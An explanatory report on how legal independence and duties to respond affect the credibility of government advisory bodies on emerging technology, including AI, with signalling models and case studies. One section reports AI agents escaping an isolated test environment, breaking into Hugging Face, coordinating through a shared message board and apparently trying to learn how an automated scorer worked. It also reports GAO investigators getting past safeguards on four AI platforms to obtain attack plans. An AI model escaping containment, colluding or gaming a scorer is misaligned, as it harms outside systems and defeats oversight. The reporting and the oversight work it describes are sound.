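# Legal independence and mandated government responses for expert advisory bodies on emerging technology

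## What expert advisory bodies do and why they need to be believed

An expert advisory body is a standing group of experts that gives findings or recommendations to a government but cannot make or enforce rules. Most governments have several, covering subjects such as climate targets, vaccines, reactor safety and public finances. More recently, bodies have been set up to advise on artificial intelligence, including the Scientific Panel under the European Union's AI Act and a United Nations panel. The minister, department or agency that a body advises is its host. The host often also appoints the members, pays for the work or supplies the staff.

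An expert advisory body can have an effect only by telling people what it has found. Its advice may change a decision if the host, the legislature, the press and the companies concerned believe it, but the body cannot withdraw a licence or impose a fine if they don't.

### Advisers, regulators, auditors and investigators

Nuclear regulation in the United States illustrates the difference between advising and regulating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews many of the same safety questions and gives the Commission advice that it is free to reject.

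Auditors are harder to distinguish from advisers, because they mostly cannot make rules either. An auditor checks how public bodies and programmes have performed, usually for a legislature and with a legal right to see records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress, and its work sometimes resembles what an AI advisory body might do. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested four widely used AI platforms to see whether they would help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the audit.

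Accident investigators make recommendations, as advisory bodies do, but they investigate events that have already happened and often have stronger powers. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works out the probable cause and can subpoena evidence. Advisory bodies typically have no subpoena power, and their hosts tend to ask them how likely a future harm is and what the government should do about it.

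Some advisory bodies are scientific units inside government, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Their full-time technical staff can run experiments that a committee of professors meeting a few times a year cannot. They also work for the department that will have to deal with the consequences of their findings.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

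People can disregard advice for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. The usual terms for those reasons come from David Cash and colleagues, who studied how science reaches decision makers in environmental and development policy. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they argued that efforts to use science are more likely to succeed when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. The article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*.

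*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a companion working paper, gives fuller definitions. Information is credible to someone who perceives it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a choice that person faces and arrives in time to matter. It is legitimate if the person sees the process behind it as unbiased and fair, with the right interests and concerns taken into account.

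Advice can fall short on any one of these three attributes even when it meets the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific exercise, but its main intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists chose to answer. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put great effort into peer review and vetting participants, but in the panel's early years members from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved. Cash and colleagues concluded that advice has to meet a threshold on all three attributes, and with several audiences at the same time.

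They also found that strengthening one of the three can weaken another. Involving officials when experts choose their questions makes the answers more relevant, but it can make the science look politically influenced. Excluding officials protects credibility but risks producing a report that nobody in government has any use for. Most legal protections for advisers work by distancing the experts from their host, so they also risk making the advice less relevant.

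Cash and colleagues observed in their working paper that people who cannot assess the science judge its credibility "by proxy". Most ministers, legislators and journalists are in this position most of the time. They look at whether the process seemed to let interests decide the result, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. This is the paper's most useful idea for judging legal design, because a law can alter the first two proxies, although it cannot give a new body a record of having been right. A statute can settle who picks the experts and whether the host may edit the report, and anyone can look the statute up.

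This account is incomplete because it concerns only perception, and a body may be trusted more or less than it deserves. For judging legal rules, it is better to define credibility as the degree to which an audience has good reason to believe the body's findings. A rule that makes advisers look independent while leaving the host in control would raise credibility in the 2002 paper's sense but not in this stricter sense.

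The working paper bases its three-way distinction between credibility, relevance and legitimacy on case studies of water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Case studies can show that advice failed for lack of relevance or legitimacy, but not how much of each is enough, and Cash and colleagues did not claim to know the thresholds. The distinction does seem to apply in other fields. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* examined how the World Health Organization's malaria advisers dealt with two preventive drug treatments, one for infants and one for children during the malaria season. Even in that very technical setting, technically good evidence did not secure full agreement. The experts also wanted evidence that fitted the policy question, and they worried about whether the process of weighing it was legitimate.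 A related study, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, used nearly the same three headings (with "quality" in place of credibility), but it took them from Cash and colleagues as its starting framework, so it is weaker as an independent test of whether these are the right three.

### Independence in law and in practice

Legal independence means that the law protects an advisory body from its host. This protection can cover the body's existence, the appointment and removal of its members, its funding, its staff and its agenda. Actual independence means that members are free from pressure in practice, regardless of their legal protection.

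An advisory body can have legal independence without actual independence, or the reverse. A member whom no minister can dismiss may still soften a paragraph because her term ends next year and she wants to be reappointed. A committee with no statutory basis may speak freely for a decade because successive ministers tolerate it, and then face a minister who won't. The quality of the advice depends on actual independence, but outsiders can rarely observe it because they can only read documents such as an appointments clause, not listen to phone calls between a chair and a permanent secretary.

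An expert advisory body's independence depends mostly on a few legal features. The founding law determines who can abolish the body, choose or remove its members and cut its budget. If a minister created the body by decision, a minister can usually abolish it the same way. The mandate sets out what the body must, may and may not do, including whether it has own-initiative power, meaning the right to start an inquiry that its host did not request. A publication right lets the body release its findings without the host's permission.

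The fourth feature is a duty to respond, which legally requires the host to answer the advice, usually in public and by a deadline. Its stronger form, "comply or explain", requires the host either to follow the advice or to explain publicly why it has not. Finally, confidentiality rules set how far members may deliberate in private and what they may do with restricted information, which means state secrets, trade secrets and hazardous technical details that the body may see but not freely disclose.

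### Why advice on frontier AI is hard to check

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outsiders have more trouble checking claims about these models than claims about, say, sea levels, which many institutions measure and report publicly.

Developers hold most of the evidence, including models that nobody outside has used, training data and logs of what the models did. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a Frontier Risk Report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR could write the report because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a good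 deal of non-public information. Readers cannot check the 44 cases against the raw material. METR thinks outside investigators need more than they usually get, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

The technology also changes faster than committees work. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra explained why better-secured test environments would not be enough: "Your agents are going to be much more capable in six months." GAO's tests faced the same problem. GAO ran them in the spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the results reflected a single point in time, and also that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. The finding still has value, but someone checking it in November could not assume that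 the spring's models and safeguards were still in place.

Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms, obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing, and judged the resulting attack plans largely viable. GAO withheld the prompts and methods from the public report and didn't identify the platforms in its detailed findings, presumably because a complete account would also serve as instructions. In a written response, OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its methodology and stood by its conclusion. The public can't check the evidence to settle the dispute, so readers have to decide how far to trust GAO. An advisory body on frontier AI would face the same kind of dispute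 without the reputation GAO has had about a century to build.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

All these difficulties arose in one episode. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had turned off the safeguards used in its commercial products and was relying on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were active there for about two and a half days.

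Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to cybersecurity benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible. Citing the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August, Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that a team inside the company had noticed models under test reaching the open internet as early as late May. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

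OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report came out the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators, working from traces on their own systems, thought the agents were after the benchmark's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' recorded reasoning, thought the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face's explanation would probably have gone unchallenged.

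OpenAI set the terms of that access, which put it in roughly the position of a host with its advisers. It limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, considered the later episode arguably more important. The researchers had six days on the premises, in three visits, and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Axios noted that one of those agents had taken part in the hack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement.

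In their favour, the investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They said OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those noted in the report, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. But an unusually frank footnote shows how investigators can be honest without being independent. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had been aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, they wrote, but they stood by their substantive claims.

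Public authorities acted later. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that OpenAI faced a Senate investigation and that Senator Josh Hawley was demanding details of the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and sued it on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

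California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the date of the suit. These figures count the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI disclosed the larger number because of the subpoena. If the figures are right, an office that could compel answers knew of about three times as many cases as an adviser without legal powers could have learned of from OpenAI's public reports.

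## Why a government's control over its advisers weakens their findings

The argument that a host's control makes its advisers' findings less believable has four steps:

1. The host has an interest in what the answer is.
2. The host can change the answer or keep it from coming out.
3. The audience knows both of these things.
4. The audience therefore gives the findings less weight than it would give the same findings from a body outside the host's control.

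The host's interest in what its advisers find varies a lot. A department that has spent years promoting an industry would rather not hear that the industry's product is dangerous, while a ministry that wants a bigger budget might welcome alarming findings. The argument is weak on the many technical questions where the host has no preference or needs the truth in order to decide.

A host can influence a report without rewriting it, by appointing agreeable members, asking a narrow question or delaying publication. Advisers who want to stay on good terms with the host may also hold back without being asked, a pressure that the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged.

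Readers can rarely see whether a government interfered with an expert report, but knowing that it could have is enough to make them trust the report less. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 20% chance of posing a serious risk, and that an expert body raises the alarm in 90% of serious cases and 10% of the others. If nobody can interfere with the body, a reassuring report lowers a reader's estimate from 20% to about 3%. If readers think there is an even chance that the government turns any alarming report into a reassuring one, a reassuring report lowers their estimate only to about 13%. Readers discount reassuring reports in this way even if the government never interferes, because they can't tell it apart from one that does.

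### What an interested source can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants something different. The speaker knows the value of some quantity and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the value lies in. The listener can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

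*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives formulas for a standard version. If the true value is $\theta$ and the listener's action is $a$, the listener loses $(\theta - a)^2$ and the speaker loses $(\theta + b - a)^2$, where $b$ is the speaker's bias. Suppose the speaker is a host, the risk lies on a scale from 0 to 100 with every level equally likely, and the host wants the public to react as if the risk were 10 points lower than it is.

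The host can't credibly report exact figures in this setting. If the public took them at face value, a host facing a risk of 50 would announce 40, and the public, expecting this, would stop taking them at face value. At most, the host can credibly convey whether the risk is above or below 70. The public reacts to "below 70" as if the risk were 35 and to "above 70" as if it were 85. A host that knows the risk is exactly 70 wants a reaction of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Hosts facing a higher or lower risk prefer the true message. If the host's bias shrinks to 5 points, the host can convey three ranges, and if the bias reaches 25 points, it can convey nothing.

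This vagueness also hurts the host. In Wolitzky's version, both sides do better when the listener is left less uncertain, so a host that could bind itself before learning the facts would choose to reveal everything. Its incentives change once the minister has an awkward report. This is a good reason to put independence into law instead of relying on a minister's promise, although the result depends on the particular losses Wolitzky assumes.

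### When silence counts as bad news

The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model can say anything without penalty. An expert report is harder to fake because the panel's members are named and others can usually inspect its method. For many host governments, withholding a report is more realistic than falsifying it, and economists have studied withholding separately.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who may stay silent but cannot lie. In his example, the seller has a box of 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best by disclosing the true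 number.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also found that when the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items and leaves out the rest. A host could do something similar when it writes the short summary of a long technical report, since most readers will see only the summary.

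Full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to detect that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged this assumption, writing that the buyer can in effect verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that the assumption could be dropped by making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but he didn't pursue this.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One of his answers, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it, is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any cannot prove it. Smith gives the value that investors assign to a silent firm as

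$$\frac{p\mu + (1-p)F(T)\,E[x \mid x<T]}{p + (1-p)F(T)}$$

$p$ is the chance that the manager knows nothing, $\mu$ is the firm's average value before any news, and $T$ is the value below which an informed manager keeps quiet. $F(T)$ is the chance that the true value $x$ falls below $T$. The formula is a weighted average of $\mu$ and the average value of firms below $T$. Managers with bad news get a higher price than their firms are worth because investors can't tell them apart from managers with no news.

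Silence is also harder to interpret when publishing is expensive. Smith shows that some firms with fairly good news will then stay silent too. Similarly, if readers accept that an advisory body's report might help an attacker, they can no longer treat its absence as proof of bad news.

### A worked example of withheld reports

The earlier figures show how much the audience's knowledge matters. The prior chance of a serious risk is again 20%, and the body reports alarm in 90% of serious cases and 10% of other cases. The host now cannot alter reports, but it withholds all the alarming ones and releases all the reassuring ones.

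Take 1,000 cases in which the body writes a report and the public knows it. The risk is serious in 200 of them, and the body reports alarm in 180. It also reports alarm in 80 of the 800 other cases. The host therefore stays silent 260 times, and the risk is serious in 180 of those:

$$\frac{180}{180+80} \approx 69\%$$

Publishing the alarming report would have produced the same estimate, so the host gains nothing by hiding it.

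Now suppose the host commissions a report only half the time, independently of the risk, and the public cannot tell when. In 500 of the 1,000 cases no report exists, and the risk is serious in 100 of those. In the other 500 the body writes 130 alarming reports, 90 of them about serious risks. The public hears nothing in all 630 cases:

$$\frac{100+90}{500+130} \approx 30\%$$

The host now faces a public estimate of 30% when it buries an alarming report, instead of 69%. The estimate after silence depends on how often the public expects a report to exist:

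| Chance that the body wrote a report | Public's estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 69% |

This is why a fixed reporting calendar matters. If the law requires a report by a certain date every year, everyone knows that one should exist, and a host that misses the date loses its best excuse for not producing one. In the last step of the table, going from 90% to 100% adds about 15 points, more than going from 10% to 50%, so a calendar that lets the host skip an occasional year gives up much of the benefit.

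Irregular reporting also hurts honest hosts. When no report exists, the public's estimate still rises from 20% to 30%, although nothing has happened to justify the increase. The average estimate across all 1,000 cases stays at 20%, so if the public reasons this way, the host gains nothing overall by withholding reports. Withholding only makes people worry too little when there is an alarming report and too much when there is none.

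A publication calendar doesn't cover urgent findings that arise between scheduled dates, or inquiries that nobody outside the host expects. A public register of inquiries under way would help in those cases. If the body could release its own reports, readers wouldn't have to guess why no report had appeared.

### Whether real audiences discount

These calculations assume that the public thinks carefully about missing information, but laboratory evidence suggests that many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback.

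This weakens the case for relying on a fixed reporting schedule alone. If half the public in the worked example ignored the missing report and stayed at 20%, the average estimate when no report appeared would be about 45% rather than 69%, and the government would again benefit from withholding it. An annual report also gives people few chances to learn from experience. Control over advisers therefore leads attentive readers to discount findings that may be sound and leaves inattentive readers too easily reassured.

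Hosts may also be more forthcoming than the theory implies. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests reputation and fear of lawsuits as reasons. A minister who expects a finding to leak has a similar reason to publish it.

Survey experiments could test whether people believe independent experts more, but the evidence is limited. *People trust scientific experts more than the government* (2018), a release from Queen Mary University of London, describes three large experiments in the UK and the US. Participants judged "nudges", small changes meant to improve people's everyday decisions, which were introduced by either leading scientists or a government working group. Participants trusted the scientists far more, even when the researchers had made the nudge up. However, the working group consisted of policy makers and special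 interest groups, so it differed from the scientists in expertise and interests as well as in its tie to government. The trust in invented nudges is also a warning that people can believe a source more than its claims deserve.

Other studies vary something close to independence. Caitlin Drummond and colleagues compared trust in a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board of academic scientists with trust in one of industry scientists. According to ASU News' *General public sees government science advisers through political lens, ASU researcher finds* (2020), people's politics shaped how they saw the advisers. The experiment varied who sat on the board, while the agency hosted it in both versions.

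The European Food Safety Authority is a useful test case because it assesses risks and leaves the decisions to others. Rimkutė and Mazepus used it in an experiment with Dutch citizens in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, but they were studying expertise and reputation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc addressed independence more directly in *Independent agencies, credible policies?*. They expected stakeholders to judge the Authority's credibility partly by its insulation from politics and partly by whether its conclusions matched their existing beliefs. In *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, Mazepus and Rimkutė examined independence alongside competence and warmth, which is the right kind of comparison for separating the effect of independence from that of skill.

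These experiments don't support a single effect size for advisory bodies, because they compare different things and some measure trust while others measure legitimacy. Participants also learn about the source during the experiment, whereas most members of the public have never read an advisory body's founding law. Legislators and journalists are more likely to know who can dismiss the chair, and their reactions probably matter more.

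### Bias, competence and democracy

Independent experts have interests of their own. They may want research funding, or they may have spent a career defending one theory, and AI experts often have ties to the companies they assess. Crawford and Sobel's result applies to them as much as to a minister, because it depends on how far the speaker's preferences are from the listener's.

The best reply is that legal independence removes the bias of the government whose decisions are at stake, which could otherwise affect every member at once. Members' personal biases can differ, which helps. Wolitzky shows that a decision maker with two advisers can sometimes get the truth from both by responding to any disagreement with an action that neither wants. He says the simplest version of this rests on an assumption that may not be realistic, and it would offer little protection if the advisers colluded.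 The reply therefore works for a panel with mixed views and interests, but protecting a like-minded panel may just replace the government's bias with the members' own.

Another objection is that independence does not make a body competent. This is correct, and the public can learn less from an incompetent independent body than from a skilled one that faces interference. Suppose a fully independent body raises the alarm in 60% of serious cases and 40% of others. Its alarm raises the public's estimate that a case is serious from 20% to only 27%, and its reassurance lowers the estimate to 14%. When the skilled body's host rewrites half of its alarming reports, an alarm that gets out still raises the estimate to 69%. Even its reassurance, which may be a rewritten alarm, lowers the estimate to 13%.

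Government control doesn't make anyone more skilled, so the objection doesn't refute the original argument. It does count against any protection that cuts experts off from the data and technical staff they need.

An independent body that only advises leaves the decision to the elected government, which can read the report, disagree with it and do something else. This weakens the democratic objection that experts whom voters cannot remove should not constrain elected governments. The government loses only the ability to hide what the experts told it, and voters need that information to judge its decision. An elected legislature also writes the law that protects the body and can repeal it.

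But a prestigious panel can make a lawful choice politically difficult by publishing advice against it, and it can present a value judgement as a technical finding. Experts may be the best people to estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger a country should accept in return for cheaper medicine or faster growth. An independent body should therefore separate its estimates from its recommendations and state the value judgements behind those recommendations.

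An advisory body should also have to defend its work. Wood and Landwehr argue in *Reconciling credibility and accountability* that expert bodies can be both independent and democratically accountable, because accountability can add to their credibility. For example, a parliamentary committee can question the body's members in public about their methods and past errors without having the power to change its report.

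## Protection by statute: existence, appointment, removal and money

Legislatures can repeal the laws that protect advisory bodies, so legal independence is never complete. A good founding law makes interference harder by specifying who must act, and how publicly, before a body loses its members or its budget. Legal protection has six parts, and a law can grant some without the others.

| What the founding law settles | What a host can do if the law leaves it open |
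|---|---|
| Who can abolish the body | Close it after an unwelcome report, or before one |
| Who appoints members, and from which fields | Choose people who already agree with the host |
| Who can remove members, and on what grounds | Dismiss a critic, or let members know that it could |
| How long terms last, and whether members can serve again | Reappoint agreeable members and let critics' terms run out |
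| Who sets the budget | Cut off the money and leave the body standing |
| Who employs the secretariat | Control which data and drafts the members see |

A gap in one protection can undo the others. For example, protection from dismissal does little for a member who needs the minister to reappoint her. Long, non-renewable terms remove that pressure, but the body then loses people just as they have learned the job. Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop a host from replacing everyone at once, but they delay a takeover more than they prevent it. On a five-member board with evenly staggered six-year terms, a president who serves four years will fill three or four seats without firing anybody.

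Part-time experts also depend heavily on their secretariat, which gathers evidence, writes first drafts and arranges meetings. If its staff work for the host department, their careers depend on the same department that the experts' report may embarrass.

### Two British AI bodies without a statute

The UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise on the use of data and AI. Ministers had raised the prospect of putting it on a statutory footing, and staff assumed it would leave government, according to a former senior official quoted in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. But by the time the centre was on its seventh secretary of state, the official said, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology absorbed it completely in 2023.

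That September the department closed the centre's eight-member advisory board without announcing it. Officials changed the board's web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. The interim chair, Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge, said nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. The AI Council, another group of outside experts with no statutory basis, had held its last meeting in June. The UK had lost two standing sources of outside advice on AI within a few months, while the prime minister was preparing to host a global summit on the subject.

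The department said in its defence that board members had fixed terms and that it could now draw on a wider range of experts. The second point has some merit, since a pool of specialists can cover more subjects than eight people can. But officials decide whom in the pool to call and what to ask them. The board had kept minutes, and its members had come through the standard public appointments process. A former member said that the board's range of backgrounds and expertise had helped give the centre its independence.

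The case is evidence of how easily a host can close a non-statutory body. Ministers didn't need a vote in Parliament or a reason for dismissal. If an act had founded the board, they would have had to ask Parliament to repeal it and defend the decision in debate. The case is weaker evidence that ministers closed the board because of a particular finding. The Record's account doesn't show this, and a change of priorities explains the closure at least as well, because the board worked on everyday uses of algorithms in public services and the government had just put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce.

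### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give its members technical advice from outside the executive branch. The design looks strong on most of the six parts. The governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The board chose the director, who served a six-year term, and the office employed its own analysts.

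In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut spending and wanted to begin with Congress, stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. It closed that September. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it still exists in law, without staff or money. In 2019 the House of Representatives tried to revive it with $6 million, but the final spending bill left the money out.

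The bipartisan board protected the content of the office's reports, because neither party could control them alone, but it couldn't protect the office's budget. A legislature has to pass a new law to abolish a statutory body, but it can end the body's annual funding by leaving a line out of the budget. With permanent or multi-year funding, opponents would have needed a majority to vote specifically to close the office, though the majority in 1995 probably would have done so.

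Critics called the office slow and said it duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s, so it is hard to tell whether Congress defunded it to save money or to retaliate. The United States then went for years without an equivalent, though GAO now carries out technology assessments for Congress.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

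The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 established the UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and requires ministers to consult it before they change which drugs the law controls. The act lets the home secretary choose the council's members and chair, and the Home Office supplies its secretariat.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council in 2009. In a lecture that year, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and he criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice. On 30 October, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, told him to resign. Johnson reasoned that nobody can advise a government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt replied that he had been presenting scientific evidence as an academic. Five other members resigned within a fortnight.

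Johnson had a point about roles, because a minister has to be able to talk frankly with an adviser, and that is harder if the adviser may publicly attack the decision the next week. But the lecture dealt with the relative harms of drugs, the subject on which the council advises. If a chair can lose his post for repeating the evidence after the government has rejected it, the remaining members know they could lose theirs for doing the same.

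The government responded in March 2010 with its Principles of Scientific Advice to Government, and the Ministerial Code requires ministers to have regard to them. Under the principles:

- Advisers may communicate their advice publicly, subject to normal confidentiality rules, even when it appears to conflict with government policy.
- They should make clear in what capacity they are speaking.
- A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair first, especially on matters of significant public interest.
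- Neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

The principles would make repeating the Nutt dismissal more embarrassing, but they don't list grounds for removal or give a dismissed adviser a way to appeal. A minister could also cite the clause on mutual trust to justify a dismissal.

A less well-known change weakened the council's position. The 1971 act required its membership to include people from named fields, including veterinary medicine. When the veterinary member resigned in March 2010, people began to ask whether the council was lawfully constituted, and therefore whether ministers could rely on its advice to ban the stimulant mephedrone. The rule had given members some leverage, because a few resignations could hold up a minister's plans. Parliament removed the list of required fields in 2011, which made the council easier to run and gave the home secretary more freedom in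 choosing its members.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 of its members, accusing the committee of serving the vaccine industry. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, reports that he appointed replacements within about two days, without the usual outreach and vetting. The newsletter, which sides with Kennedy's opponents, also reports that CDC scientists were not allowed to present their own data at the meetings that followed. If so, the host used its control over staff as well as appointments.

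The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the government. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy issued a preliminary injunction, which applies temporarily while the case continues. He found that the appointments had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to have a fairly balanced membership. He wrote that only six of the 15 current members appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*).

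The order blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended every vote the new committee had taken, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). It also suspended a shorter childhood vaccine schedule that the health department had issued in January without consulting the committee. The government argued that Kennedy could do this because ACIP was a "purely advisory entity". Murphy disagreed, because several federal laws tie insurance coverage and other benefits to the committee's recommendations.

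Murphy's order dealt with who may join the committee and left the removals in place, so the dismissed experts did not get their seats back. But outsiders could enforce the balance rule in court and undo a year of the committee's votes, which was not possible under Britain's 2010 principles.

Retsef Levi, one of Kennedy's appointees, objected that a judge is not qualified to assess vaccine experts (tdefender, *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*). His comments appeared in the newsletter of Children's Health Defense, a group that has itself tried to join the case. The objection would be strong if Murphy had ranked immunologists by merit, but checking whether members have worked on vaccines at all takes much less expertise, and the committee's charter calls for such knowledge. A court would find it harder to apply a rule requiring balance between viewpoints.

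The court's order has left the committee unable to work. The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees, and accepted the suspension of the votes and the new schedule for now. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer said Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because any new appointments might be challenged in court too. Chief Judge David Barron also doubted the order, saying it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

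The appeal was still pending in mid-November. Jaxen counts three cancelled meetings and gives the next date as 24–26 February 2027 in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post hostile to the injunction. The CDC called for nominations on 30 October. If the committee meets in February, it will have gone 14 months without a meeting.

IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a flu vaccine that regulators had approved in August, because his insurer said it would not cover the vaccine without an ACIP recommendation. If the committee recommends a new vaccine in January 2027 instead of December 2026, some insurers may not have to cover it until 2029. These links to other laws helped the plaintiffs in court, but they also gave people more reason to capture the committee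 and made its absence more harmful.

### The president's power to remove board members

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress on how they affect privacy. It can't order an agency to stop anything, so its legal position is a useful guide to what an American advisory board on AI could expect. The Senate confirms its five members for six-year terms.

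In January 2025 a White House official emailed two Democratic members of the U.S. privacy oversight board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign or lose their posts. President Trump had nominated both in 2018. He also removed the third Democrat, which left the board with one active member, two short of a quorum, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*.

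LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the whole purpose of their removal was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* gives the history. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the board to take them back. The board's statute does not expressly limit removal, but he held that the board's design as an independent body implied a limit.

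The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order on 1 July. It reasoned in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction that the text did not state, but only for officials who decide cases as judges do. The board's job is to analyse and advise, so its members had no implied protection.

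A president needs less control over people who can only write reports than over people who can fine a company. Yet the court gave more protection to officials who issue binding decisions, reasoning that judges have a special need to be free from interference. An advisory board's reports are also worth little if its members fear dismissal, but the court did not consider that argument.

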